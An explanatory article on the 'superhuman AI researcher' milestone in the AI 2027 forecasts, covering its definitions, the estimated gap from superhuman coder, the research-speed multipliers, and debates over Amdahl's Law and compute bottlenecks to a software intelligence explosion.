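# The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone in AI 2027

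## What counts as a superhuman AI researcher

The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is a milestone in forecasts of AI progress, reached when AI does all the cognitive work of AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best researchers at an AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland defined it in April 2025. It matters to them because AI research produces better AI. A company that has automated this research might see its systems improve faster and faster on the chips it already owns, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion.

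The milestone is part of the *AI 2027* project (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might get from the clumsy AI agents of 2025 to superintelligence. The story has one ending in which the race against China continues and another in which the company slows down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, worked on the content with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. 2027 was the year the authors thought most likely at the time, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Several forecasts accompany the story, and two of them estimate when AI will reach given levels of ability. The timelines forecast covers the period from the present until AI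 can take over coding. The takeoff forecast starts from that point, which it sets at March 2027, and estimates how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the takeoff forecast helped to space out the milestones in the story but otherwise mainly explained the authors' reasoning.

### Four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divide that road into four milestones.

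| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | All the coding in AI research, as well as the company's best coder, 30 times faster and with 30 times as many agents as there are human researchers | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, to the same standard of speed and number | August 2027 |
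| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, with a lead over the best researcher twice as large as that researcher's lead over the company's median one | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

AI 2027 measures a researcher's skill by the value of their labour and compares it on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the gap in the SIAR row means squaring the ratio. If the best researcher's work were worth three times the median researcher's (an invented figure), a SIAR's would be worth nine times the best researcher's. The definition of ASI applies roughly the same rule to every cognitive task, with a whole profession as the comparison group instead of one company.

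The difference between SC and SAR is research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into implementation, which means coding, running and monitoring experiments, and selection, which means coming up with ideas, deciding which deserve computing power, and interpreting the results. Research taste is their term for skill at selection. They expect AI to automate implementation first, because examples of code are plentiful and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether a research idea was good. Their main case therefore includes a period in which elite human scientists direct large teams of AI coders.

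For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, the research group Epoch AI asked some AI researchers about their jobs. Their answers divided the work more finely, into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The first four fit the two-way split, but the last two don't quite fit, which suggests that the job of an AI researcher has no exact boundaries.

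### The definition, clause by clause

The definition of SAR is short because it borrows most of its content from the definition of SC. A SAR only has to match the quality of the company's best human researcher across all the cognitive parts of the job. Much of what makes it superhuman is its speed and the number of copies that can run.

"30 times faster" refers to how quickly the agent finishes tasks. An agent that thinks at ten times human speed would qualify if it needed only a third as many steps as a human, but one that writes at 30 times human speed would not if it kept pursuing approaches that didn't work.

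The company must also be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland fix that headcount at the level they projected in 2025, assuming no research automation, so a company can't reach the milestone by laying people off. One agent may use several copies of the model at once, for example to try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. The authors guess that OpenBrain will have 200,000 copies in 2027, which they treat as equivalent to 50,000 agents that each finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best humans. Having 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast, gives 900 times the labour, not counting the benefit of every worker being as good as the best.

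All of this has to fit into 5% of the company's computing budget, a condition SAR inherits from the definition of SC. AI 2027 uses 5% because that is about the share it expected AI projects to be spending on automated research by then. Without a cap, a company could claim a SAR that left no chips free for the experiments.

A SAR must also be broad enough to do the same, on average, for other top researchers with complementary skills, because 30 copies of one researcher would share that person's gaps.

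The last condition, given in a footnote, is that the speed measure excludes time spent waiting for experiments and every other bottleneck that isn't cognitive. If a training run takes two weeks, a SAR still has to wait two weeks. SAR is therefore a threshold for labour. AI 2027 separately estimates the resulting pace of research at 25 times the human-only pace, far below 900.

An AI can transform research without reaching any milestone on the list. One that picks experiments better than any human but codes badly isn't a SAR, because it can't do the whole job, and it isn't an SC either. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a similar case to answer the claim that if implementation takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, research can go at most twice as fast. If the AI chose far better experiments, researchers would learn far more from each one, and progress could more than double even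 if coding were no faster.

If the first superhuman coder (SC) also has a top researcher's taste, it is a SAR from the day it arrives, and the gap between the two milestones is zero. A SAR cannot arrive before the first SC, because coding is part of research.

A system that equals the best researcher in every respect, but works at human speed and is too expensive to run in large numbers, fails the 2025 definition because it misses two of the conditions.

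### Agent-4

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, human researchers slowly become less useful in the period before SAR. By June 2027, the best humans at OpenBrain no longer code. They still contribute some taste and planning ability that the models have trouble replicating, but when they propose an idea, the AIs often report that they tested it in depth three weeks earlier and found it unpromising.

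In AI 2027, a single copy of Agent-4 running at human speed is already better at AI research than any human, so the quality of its research is well above the SAR standard. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, and a year of subjective time passes for them every week. Overall algorithmic progress speeds up by only about 50 times because the company is short of computing power for experiments.

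*AI 2027* is slightly inconsistent about when SAR arrives. The Agent-4 chapter is headed "September 2027: Agent-4, the Superhuman AI Researcher", but a table in that chapter puts SAR in August. The August chapter describes Agent-4 as upcoming, yet it credits OpenBrain's AIs with a 25-fold research speed-up, the figure that the takeoff forecast attaches to SAR. Probably OpenBrain reaches SAR in August and the September chapter introduces a system that is already past it.

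### Later wordings

In December 2025 the group replaced its timelines and takeoff forecasts with a single model, and the definitions changed with it. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a SAR "can fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete." The footnotes give a more exact test. Put the AI into a present-day AI company, and it must supply as much research taste as a purely human staff would if every member had the skill of the best one. It gets 1% of the company's computing power for this. It must also qualify as an automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace the company's entire coding staff on a 5% budget. (Coding gets the larger share because companies currently spend more human labour on it than on choosing experiments.)

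The new version separates taste from coding and gives each its own budget. It also drops the requirements for 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers. The human-speed system above now counts if 1% of the company's chips can run enough copies to match a staff of top researchers, and if it can also handle the coding.

AC replaced SC as the main coding milestone at the same time. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes AC as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland calls SC similar to AC but somewhat stronger.

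The milestones beyond SAR changed as well. AI Futures Project now defines SIAR in standard deviations. Imagine unlimited draws from the process that produced the company's researchers (parallel Earths, say), find the percentile that the AI would reach among them, and convert it into a distance *s* from the median on a bell curve. SIAR arrives when

*s*(SIAR) − *s*(top human) = 2 × [*s*(top human) − *s*(median human)].

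A new milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, that means an AI that could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. ASI must surpass the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks by roughly as much as SIAR surpasses the best researcher.

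Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a third wording of SAR in November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. By then they thought SAR would likely arrive in 2027. They define it as "roughly" the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The comparison is now with the world's best researchers instead of the company's own best, and the milestone is now a choice that one could put to an executive. The wording no longer mentions budgets or copy counts, though a company making that choice would presumably consider costs.

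It also makes clear, as the word "obsolete" did not, that the December footnote and the November wording both compare AIs alone with humans alone. Neither covers whether AIs and humans together would do better than AIs alone. If they would, the humans aren't obsolete.

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes a test for full automation of AI research: whether the leading company could fire all its technical staff and see its progress slow by less than 25%, a number she calls "pretty arbitrary". Cotra also describes three related thresholds. At adequacy, AIs could make some progress without humans, even if with great difficulty. At parity, losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the humans. At supremacy, removing the humans would speed up progress, much as a human partner now only hinders a chess AI.

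On this scale, the November wording of SAR is a demanding form of parity because it compares AIs with the world's best researchers instead of the company's actual staff. "Making all human researchers obsolete" sounds much more like supremacy. Cotra's own test lies somewhat beyond parity, and AIs could pass either her test or SAR while failing the other. AIs that outperform the world's best might still be a third more productive with human colleagues, so they would qualify as a SAR but fail Cotra's test. AIs that a team of the world's best could still beat might gain little from a company's own staff, so they would pass Cotra's test but not qualify as a SAR. Forecasts of "full automation" from different people, or from the same people in different years, may refer to different events.

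### How broad is the job?

None of these wordings lists the tasks that make up AI research. Steve Newman ran into this in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Amdahl's Law is a rule from computing: the part of a process that you can't speed up limits the speed-up of the whole. In the discussion below the post, Newman imagined 200 activities within AI research, each at least 0.1% of the work. Suppose AI becomes vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at 40, but offers little help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can go at most 100 times faster. (Newman allowed that very good choices of experiment could make up for some of this.)

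Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a SAR by definition has no such gaps. It has to outperform human researchers across the board, which "must include whatever task would otherwise bottleneck", so an AI that lags on ten important activities isn't a SAR yet. Greenblatt added that a SAR has to be better than humans at "basically everything except vision", then softened this to say that it will probably need to be competitive with the best experts at nearly everything and better than them at the core of AI research.

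Newman was startled by that reading and asked for a list of what is in scope. Lifland called the request fair and said, in an exchange that Newman collected in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, that the milestone should cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to improve AI's research abilities. Lifland admitted to not having put much effort into drawing the boundary, but thought it mattered less than Newman believed, expecting AI skills to advance fairly evenly and taste to carry over well from one field to another.

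Newman then withdrew the claim that Amdahl's Law would limit progress once a milestone is reached, and said instead that the broader definition might mean the milestone takes longer to reach. This seems right, because Greenblatt's reply relies on how a SAR is defined, which doesn't affect how soon anything arrives. The more a SAR has to be able to do, the safer it is to infer fast progress from its existence, but the harder it is to build. As Greenblatt interprets it, a SAR comes close to TED-AI, which AI 2027 treats as a separate milestone.

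Greenblatt's argument doesn't address jobs that fall outside the definition of SAR, which could still hold up progress after SAR arrives. Newman suspected that improving AI also takes a lot of work outside the cycle of experiments, such as building datasets, tests and simulated training environments, some of it with help from specialists in fields like health care. Lifland's instinct was to treat data collection separately. He and Kokotajlo expect AI-generated data to ease that bottleneck, but this is a prediction about data and doesn't follow from the definition of SAR.

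## From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to go from superhuman coder (SC) to SAR in about four months. They first guessed how long the company's researchers would need to make this progress without AI help. They then divided this human-only time by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help. The multiplier grows during this period because the AI helping the researchers improves.

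### The two quantities

The human-only time is the number of years OpenBrain would take to get from an SC to a SAR if it forbade its staff to use the SC for research. They could still work on improving the SC itself. The number of researchers would stay the same, and the company would get no new chips and never train a system with more total computation than the SC needed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland hold computing power fixed to see what better software can do by itself. A company can put a better algorithm into its next training run almost immediately, but producing a better chip in large numbers takes a long time. Real companies would keep buying chips during the gap, so this assumption probably makes the forecast too slow, though the difference should be small over four months.

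A progress multiplier of 5 means that one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, meaning getting more ability out of the same computing power. The hypothetical team working without AI assistance may still experiment on AI models and use them to generate training data, since it could hardly do AI research otherwise, but it can't have AI choose, design or code the experiments.

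Dividing the human-only time by the AI speedup makes sense only if both describe the same stage of research. Lifland said on AXRP that they do, because the humans with AI and the humans without it start from the same SC and face the same remaining problems. If good ideas are getting harder to find, the human-only time should already include that. The group's companion timelines forecast, which covers the years before SC, wrongly assumed that an AI that doubles research speed would also permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, even as researchers used up the easy ideas.

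### Where the four years come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four ways the gap might look.

AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that the first SC is already a SAR or very nearly one, in which case the human-only time is zero. People are bad at predicting which skills will be hard for machines, and these are often the ones humans find easy (Moravec's paradox). Perhaps an AI that learns to code superbly also picks up research skills along the way. Or perhaps great engineers and great scientists have much the same way of planning and noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know.

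AI 2027 gives a 25% probability to a case in which the superhuman coder (SC) lacks some research skills because nobody trained it on them, and teaching them takes no more computing power than training the SC did. Engineers would then need to build new training environments, which are simulated tasks with some way of scoring the result. An AI might have to manage a team of SCs replicating a paper, predict an experiment's result before it runs, or name the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months using only earlier data. Human engineers would need about 2 years to build these environments, with an 80% interval of 1 to 4 years.

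The trouble with such tasks is that the right answer is often unclear. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that coding has the same problem. No test can fully check whether code is clean, secure and faithful to what the scientist wanted, yet by assumption someone has already trained an SC. Whatever worked for coding might work again with "a bit of extra tinkering".

In another 30% of cases, the missing skills do need more computing power. An SC might learn from medium-sized coding projects that last months of subjective time, while a SAR might have to practise running big research projects for subjective years. The company has to wait until better algorithms make this training possible on its existing chips. The estimate is about 5 years, with an interval of 2 to 15.

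The remaining 30% covers cases where the gap is a scientific problem that more engineering wouldn't solve. Research may require learning from very little data in a way that coding doesn't, and current methods may be unable to produce that ability. Or research may be so hard to judge that someone has to invent a new kind of training. Kokotajlo and Lifland again estimate about 5 years, with the same interval. They expect such barriers to take years but not decades to overcome, and cite game-playing AI, which by their count took about a decade to get from AlphaGo to the more data-efficient EfficientZero.

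This estimate assumes that the SC arrives in March 2027. AI 2027 argues that most obstacles big enough to rule out a SAR that year would have ruled out an SC too. That's a reasonable inference from an early SC, but the estimate may not hold if an SC doesn't arrive until the 2030s.

AI 2027's forecast gives a 15% chance that the gap between superhuman coder and superhuman researcher is zero, and otherwise a median of 4 years with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. Recombining the cases gives a median close to 4 years, but an upper end nearer 12 years than 10. Elsewhere, the forecast puts the upper end at 20 years. The inconsistency hardly affects the median, but it matters for how long the gap could plausibly last.

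None of these figures comes from data. A disclaimer added in December 2025 describes the forecast as substantially reliant on "intuitive judgment". Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it's hard to know how to ask anyone about them. The authors could at least survey researchers about the multipliers. According to the AI Futures Project, the forecast also used its estimate of the human-only years to work out how quickly returns to research diminish, and then applied the result to later milestones.

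### Why an SC speeds up research only five-fold

Because SCs are so fast and numerous, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose the coding part of research goes about 100 times faster. Research as a whole speeds up less, because people still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

They estimate the overall effect by asking what else a company could save if code were nearly free.

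| Effect of having SCs | Multiplies research speed by |
|---|---|
| The company can concentrate its chips on the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Teams find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fewer bugs and closer monitoring waste less computing power | 1.2 to 2 |
| Each experiment tests more things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

The first effect is the largest and the least obvious. Suppose a company's best team gets 20% of the chips. Giving it all of them today would make it only about 1.5 times faster, because the extra chips would sit idle or run unimportant jobs while the team wrote its next experiment. With an SC, the next experiment is ready almost at once, so the team could go about five times faster for a while.

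Together the effects come to 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5 and call it "just a guess". The calculation leaves out any help an SC gives with choosing experiments, which suggests a higher number. But the same method gives an implausibly high answer when extended to a SAR, which suggests a lower one. Multiplying the effects also assumes that they don't overlap, and some probably do. For example, an experiment that a team has shrunk to an hour won't run all night unwatched, so there is less waste for the SC to prevent.

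Steve Newman doubts the figure. In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, he notes that engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, and that automating 80% of their work would not be nearly enough for a five-fold speed-up. Progress also depends on chips and data, so making the staff five times as productive would speed it up by much less than a factor of five.

The first half of this is mostly a reason to think that SC is hard to build, since an AI that automates only 80% of the engineering isn't an SC. The second half bears on the multiplier, because most of the table is about substituting coding for compute, and nobody has measured how far that can go. The group's newer model at least doesn't make a multiplier of 5 look too high. Lifland recalled on AXRP that even unlimited coding labour speeds up research in that model by only about 15 times.

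### From four years to four months

If the multiplier stayed at 5, work that would take humans alone four years would take 4/5 of a year. But the AI improves during that work, and the multiplier reaches 25 by the time it is a SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland model this rise as exponential, so the multiplier is about 11 halfway from superhuman coder to SAR.

Let *f* be the share of the gap that the company has crossed. The multiplier is then 5 × 5^*f*, which is 5 at the start and 25 at the end. Each small slice of the four years takes its own length divided by the multiplier at that point, and adding up the slices gives

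(4/5) × (1 − 1/5) / ln 5 ≈ 0.4 years.

So crossing the gap takes about a tenth of the human-only time.

The simulation's median is nearer 0.3 years because there is a 15% chance that the gap is zero. When all the simulated runs are ordered from shortest to longest, the first 15% take no time. This lowers the middle run's human-only time to about 3.4 years, and a tenth of that is 0.34. The same calculation roughly reproduces the simulation's 90th percentile of 0.95 years. If the 90th percentile of the human-only time were 20 years, as in the other passage, the simulation's 90th percentile would be about two years instead.

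The range is narrower than it should be because the simulation treats the multipliers as known. Setting the SC's multiplier to the low end of its interval (3.4) changes the worked example to 0.5 years, and setting it to the high end (10) changes it to 0.26 years. The gap is also proportional to the human-only time, so any error in that estimate changes the gap by the same percentage.

Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated the gap. Their combined median was 0.55 years, with a range from 0 to 2.1. They agreed that the step would probably take months, but gave more weight to a slow transition. This is only a modest check on the result, because there were just four of them and FutureSearch co-authored the timelines forecast. Still, the FutureSearch team did not simply defer to the other authors, since Schwarz reports in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that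 it expected superhuman coding itself later than they did.

### The argument from Amdahl's Law

Newman's best-known objection concerns the whole road to superintelligence, but it applies to this stretch too. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The forecast squeezes more than a century of human-only work into a few years, so it needs enormous speed-ups.
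2. AI research consists of many different activities.
3. AI will master some of these activities well before others.
4. The activities that AI doesn't speed up limit the speed of the whole.

So progress will fall short of the multipliers. Newman thinks this problem often appears with speed-ups as small as twofold, and calls a forecast of a 2,000-fold speed-up "pricing to perfection".

If coding takes half of all research time and a superhuman coder makes it 100 times faster, research goes just under twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. For faster coding alone to make research five times faster, coding would have to take up about 81% of the time.

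The forecast is right that better-chosen experiments can make up for slow coding, which answers a simpler version of this objection. Amdahl's Law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but a team that learns more from each experiment needs fewer experiments.

Newman replied that research isn't simply experiment quality multiplied by experiment speed, so excellence in one activity won't make up for every bottleneck elsewhere. He added that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire long after it can code them.

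The second reply matters a lot for this gap. In the main case, an SC needs human scientists to direct it because its research taste isn't good enough. Better-chosen experiments can therefore explain why a SAR would be fast, but they do little to support the starting multiplier of 5, which depends on the savings in the table.

Lifland granted that this objection was "more sophisticated" than the one the forecast had addressed, but disagreed that taste would come so much later. A coding project that takes humans months is also vague and has few intermediate results that are easy to check. An AI that learns to handle such projects has to learn judgment, and Lifland expects much of that judgment to carry over to research.

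If Lifland is right, the gap between SC and SAR is short. But in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman pointed out that an SC would then have to be close to a general human-level AI, and people would have to build it without an SC to help them. On Lifland's argument, then, the step from SC to SAR is easier partly because SC is harder to reach.

Ryan Greenblatt held that a SAR has no crippling gaps by definition. He added that even if a SAR were only as good as humans at a few activities, it would still do them 30 times faster, as long as they didn't depend on something like a slow experiment. He suggested that Newman's real disagreement was with the estimate of the human-only time.

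Newman largely accepted this in the same discussion and offered two alternatives. If SAR covers everything that goes into making better models, 1.5 to 10 years is too little time for humans to get from SC to SAR. If it covers only what people usually call AI research, the multipliers should be smaller.

For the gap between SC and SAR, the arithmetic supports Greenblatt's diagnosis. If one hard-to-automate skill kept the multiplier at 5 until SAR arrived, four years of human-only research would take 0.8 years, which is twice the original answer but still less than a year. For the gap to last several years, the human-only time would have to be much longer than 4 years, or an SC would have to speed up research far less than five-fold. With 20 human-only years and a multiplier stuck at 2, the gap would last a decade.

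Hofstadter's Law gives some reason to raise the human-only time. Newman cited the law, a joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's Law into account. Greenblatt answered that unforeseen trouble would slow researchers with or without AI, so it doesn't affect the multiplier, but agreed that it does apply to the human-only times. Kokotajlo called Newman's point a reasonable criticism of forecasts that resemble planning. Greenblatt guessed that the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long, which on net would make takeoff somewhat slower.

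The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model no longer uses a human-only time as an input. In the model, the length of this step now depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste is when coding is automated, and how fast that taste improves. The group estimates that rate of improvement from how quickly AIs have moved through the range of human ability at other tasks. Researchers could in principle measure it directly, for instance by testing how well AIs predict the outcomes of experiments, but Lifland told AXRP that essentially nobody has studied it in public.

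## How much a superhuman researcher would speed up AI progress

The four-month estimate assumes that a SAR makes AI software improve 25 times as fast as humans alone could. At that pace, a company does about six months of human-only research every week. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier in three ways and got 417, 26 and 24. They set aside the 417 and chose 25.

### Where the 25 comes from

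The figure of 417 comes from extending the list of savings that gave the superhuman coder (SC) its multiplier of 5. A SAR also decides which experiments to run, so it can save more. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that it gains a factor of 2 to 8 from thinking far more about that decision and another factor of 1.5 to 5 from thinking better. They guess a further factor of 1.5 to 3 each from concentrating the chips on the best project, stopping bad experiments early and running smaller ones. But identical copies share blind spots, which they think could reduce the speed by anywhere from 0 to 70%. Even after that deduction, they wrote that the result "feels too high", and they considered the other two methods more reliable.

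The calculation behind the figure of 26 starts with a simpler case, in which every researcher at the company works 30 times faster on the same chips, so each has a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of work. The estimate of how much this would slow their research comes from informal polls. On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the computing power, and the median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times. Six AI safety researchers on Slack also answered the more relevant question of how fast their research would go with a tenth of the computing power. Their median answer was 0.6 times the current speed, with a range of 0.2 to 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 because they thought frontier research needs more computing power than safety research does.

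That figure is for a ten-fold cut, and they needed one for a 30-fold cut. Their formula is

0.4^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 0.26,

although they print the answer as 0.22. The slip is small: 30 times 0.22 is about 7, and 30 times 0.26 is about 8. The choice of 0.4 matters more. With the poll's own median of 0.6, the same step would give 14, and with its lowest answer, 0.2, it would give 3. (The authors also disagreed about sleep. AIs don't need any, and Lifland would have raised the 7 to about 10 for that reason, but Kokotajlo preferred to leave it.)

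The estimate for these sped-up humans needs three adjustments to apply to SARs. The first is that there are 30 times as many SARs as researchers, which AI 2027 guesses is worth a factor of 3. The extra workers can watch experiments as they run and stop them once the results are clear enough, or work on theory and other things that need few chips.

Every SAR is also as good as the company's best researcher. The authors asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone there were as good as the best person instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Real companies already employ some of their best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root, 2.5. The last adjustment is a "wild" guess that a workforce of near-identical copies loses somewhere between 5% and 75% of its speed to a lack of diversity.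 With a middle value of about a half,

7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26.

The 24 comes from an earlier survey of five current or former employees of frontier AI companies. In March 2024 they imagined that each person at their company had 30 AI copies, all working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of how much faster AI would progress overall ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that mean, because about half of AI progress comes from larger training runs and the SAR estimate covers only software progress. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 for quality.

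AI 2027 describes the closeness of its two estimates, 24 and 26, as surprising, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both use the same 2.5 figure, which is based on eight people, so neither estimate can be used to check it. Only the 26 includes a deduction for lost diversity. The five employees were imagining copies of all their colleagues, not thousands of copies of one top researcher, so the deduction seems to belong in the other estimate too. Applying it would lower the 24 to about 12. Both 90% intervals, 8 to 139 and 5 to 112, include 12.

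### From SAR to the superintelligent researcher

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is defined as being twice as far ahead of the best human researcher as the best is ahead of the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimate the gap between SAR and SIAR from the gap between the median researcher and SAR. They assume that each doubling of all the human effort ever spent on AI algorithms multiplies AI's research ability by the same amount. Getting from SAR to SIAR then takes twice as many doublings as getting from the median researcher's level to SAR.

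They measure effort in years of research at the 2025 pace. By their estimate, the field will have put in about 10 such years when an AI first matches the median researcher, and humans would need 5 more to reach SAR. Total effort has then grown by a factor of 1.5, from 10 to 15. Twice as many doublings means growing by 1.5 squared, or 2.25:

15 × 2.25 − 15 ≈ 19 human-only years.

The survey of eight also supplied a multiplier for SIAR. Counting research taste alone, the respondents thought a company full of its best people would go 3.25 times as fast as one full of median people. A SIAR is two such jumps above a SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. With the same exponential rise as before, the calendar time is

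(19/25) × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 ≈ 0.3 years.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate that humans would need 5 years to get from the median researcher to SAR. If they needed 10, the next gap would be 60 human-only years and almost one calendar year. If they needed 25, it would be nearly 400 human-only years and about six calendar years. (The printed upper end of the 80% interval is 56 years, but the summary table has SIAR arriving by 2034 at that percentile, so this is probably a misprint for 5.6.) Starting from a multiplier of 12 instead of 25 would double the gap to about 0.6 years. Three forecasters from FutureSearch put the gap at one year.

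### Does each doubling come faster than the last?

This calculation uses a number called *r*, which is how many times AI's research ability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In the worked example, effort grows from 10 to 15 years, which is about 0.6 doublings. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume this raises the pace of research about five-fold, or 2.3 doublings, so *r* is about 4.

Once AI does all the research, *r* decides whether progress speeds up or runs down. To double its ability again, the AI has to multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but the researchers doing it are now twice as fast. The time per doubling changes by a factor of

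2^(1/*r*) / 2.

If *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, which is called a software intelligence explosion. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though AI has replaced every human researcher.

Estimates of *r* range from below 1 to above it. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose 2023 takeoff model Kokotajlo and Lifland partly follow, started with a best guess of 2 and later lowered it to 1.2. Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Tadepalli (2026) estimated 1.07 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and compared it with published figures ranging from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models.

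| Estimate | *r* | Each doubling's length, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, worked example | 4 | 0.59 |
| Davidson, 2022 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Davidson, 2025 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Ege Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 1.15 |

The forecast used values lower than 4. The AI Futures Project later reported that its 2025 model had used 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, so each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

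Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Davidson mostly looks at how much less computing power a 2025 algorithm needs to match a 2015 AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland would rather measure how much *more* computing power the 2015 algorithm would need to match a 2025 AI, and they expect that number to be far larger. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years and still never play as well as the best chess engines. Davidson doubles *r* to allow for this, which they think is too little. They may be right, but their higher estimate is harder to check because nobody can easily run the 2015 algorithm at the scale required.

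Another efficiency figure, Tadepalli's 1.07, is the yearly growth in how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, divided by the growth in research staff. The paper's full model also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. A SAR has already taken over those tasks, so only the efficiency condition matters after SAR, and it holds in 56% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability because the data are noisy and come from past AI development, and the same applies to the 56%. The model also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments slows research.

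### Can researchers make up for a lack of chips?

The main objection to a fast takeoff centres on that omission. In a post for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that *r* is probably near or below 1 once you count research's need for experiments and data. If *r* starts above 1, they expected it to fall so soon that software efficiency would improve less than tenfold before the explosion ends. They also thought AI research requires such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate most ordinary work first.

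Economists describe the issue with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, adding more of one input eventually achieves nothing unless the other grows too. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch, which concedes that nobody has a good estimate for AI research but says the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. Epoch argues that a value that low would be enough to make a software-only explosion fizzle out.

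The extrapolation from the polls (0.4 for each ten-fold cut) assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which puts no ceiling on the speedup from extra labour. With the same 0.4 but an elasticity of 0.7, even unlimited labour could speed research up by only about 19 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland credit speed and numbers with 7 × 3 = 21, so the SAR's multiplier of 25 would fall somewhat, but not by much. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 for the later milestones are much harder to defend, because extra labour can't produce them. They have to come from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment.

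Kokotajlo and Lifland's replies mostly concern taste. They agree that experiments are a bottleneck and say their multipliers already account for it. But the eight respondents thought the best researchers would go about six times as fast as median ones *on the same chips*, and AI companies pay enormous sums for top people. AI has also kept improving with a fixed amount of computing power. On breadth, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect companies to automate AI research early anyway, because the companies have the strongest incentive to do so and plenty of data from their own work. The pay suggests that talent matters a lot at today's scale, but it doesn't show that better taste would keep speeding up research far beyond the best human's level, which the later multipliers require.

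The most direct attempt to measure the elasticity gave two opposite results. For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If a company responds by shifting heavily towards chips, then chips and researchers are good substitutes.

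If we simply count computing power, the companies did just that, and the elasticity is 2.58. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the newest models, and as models grew, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The elasticity is then about zero, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that, in that case, a software-only explosion would require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that human researchers could set one off by themselves. They find this fairly implausible.

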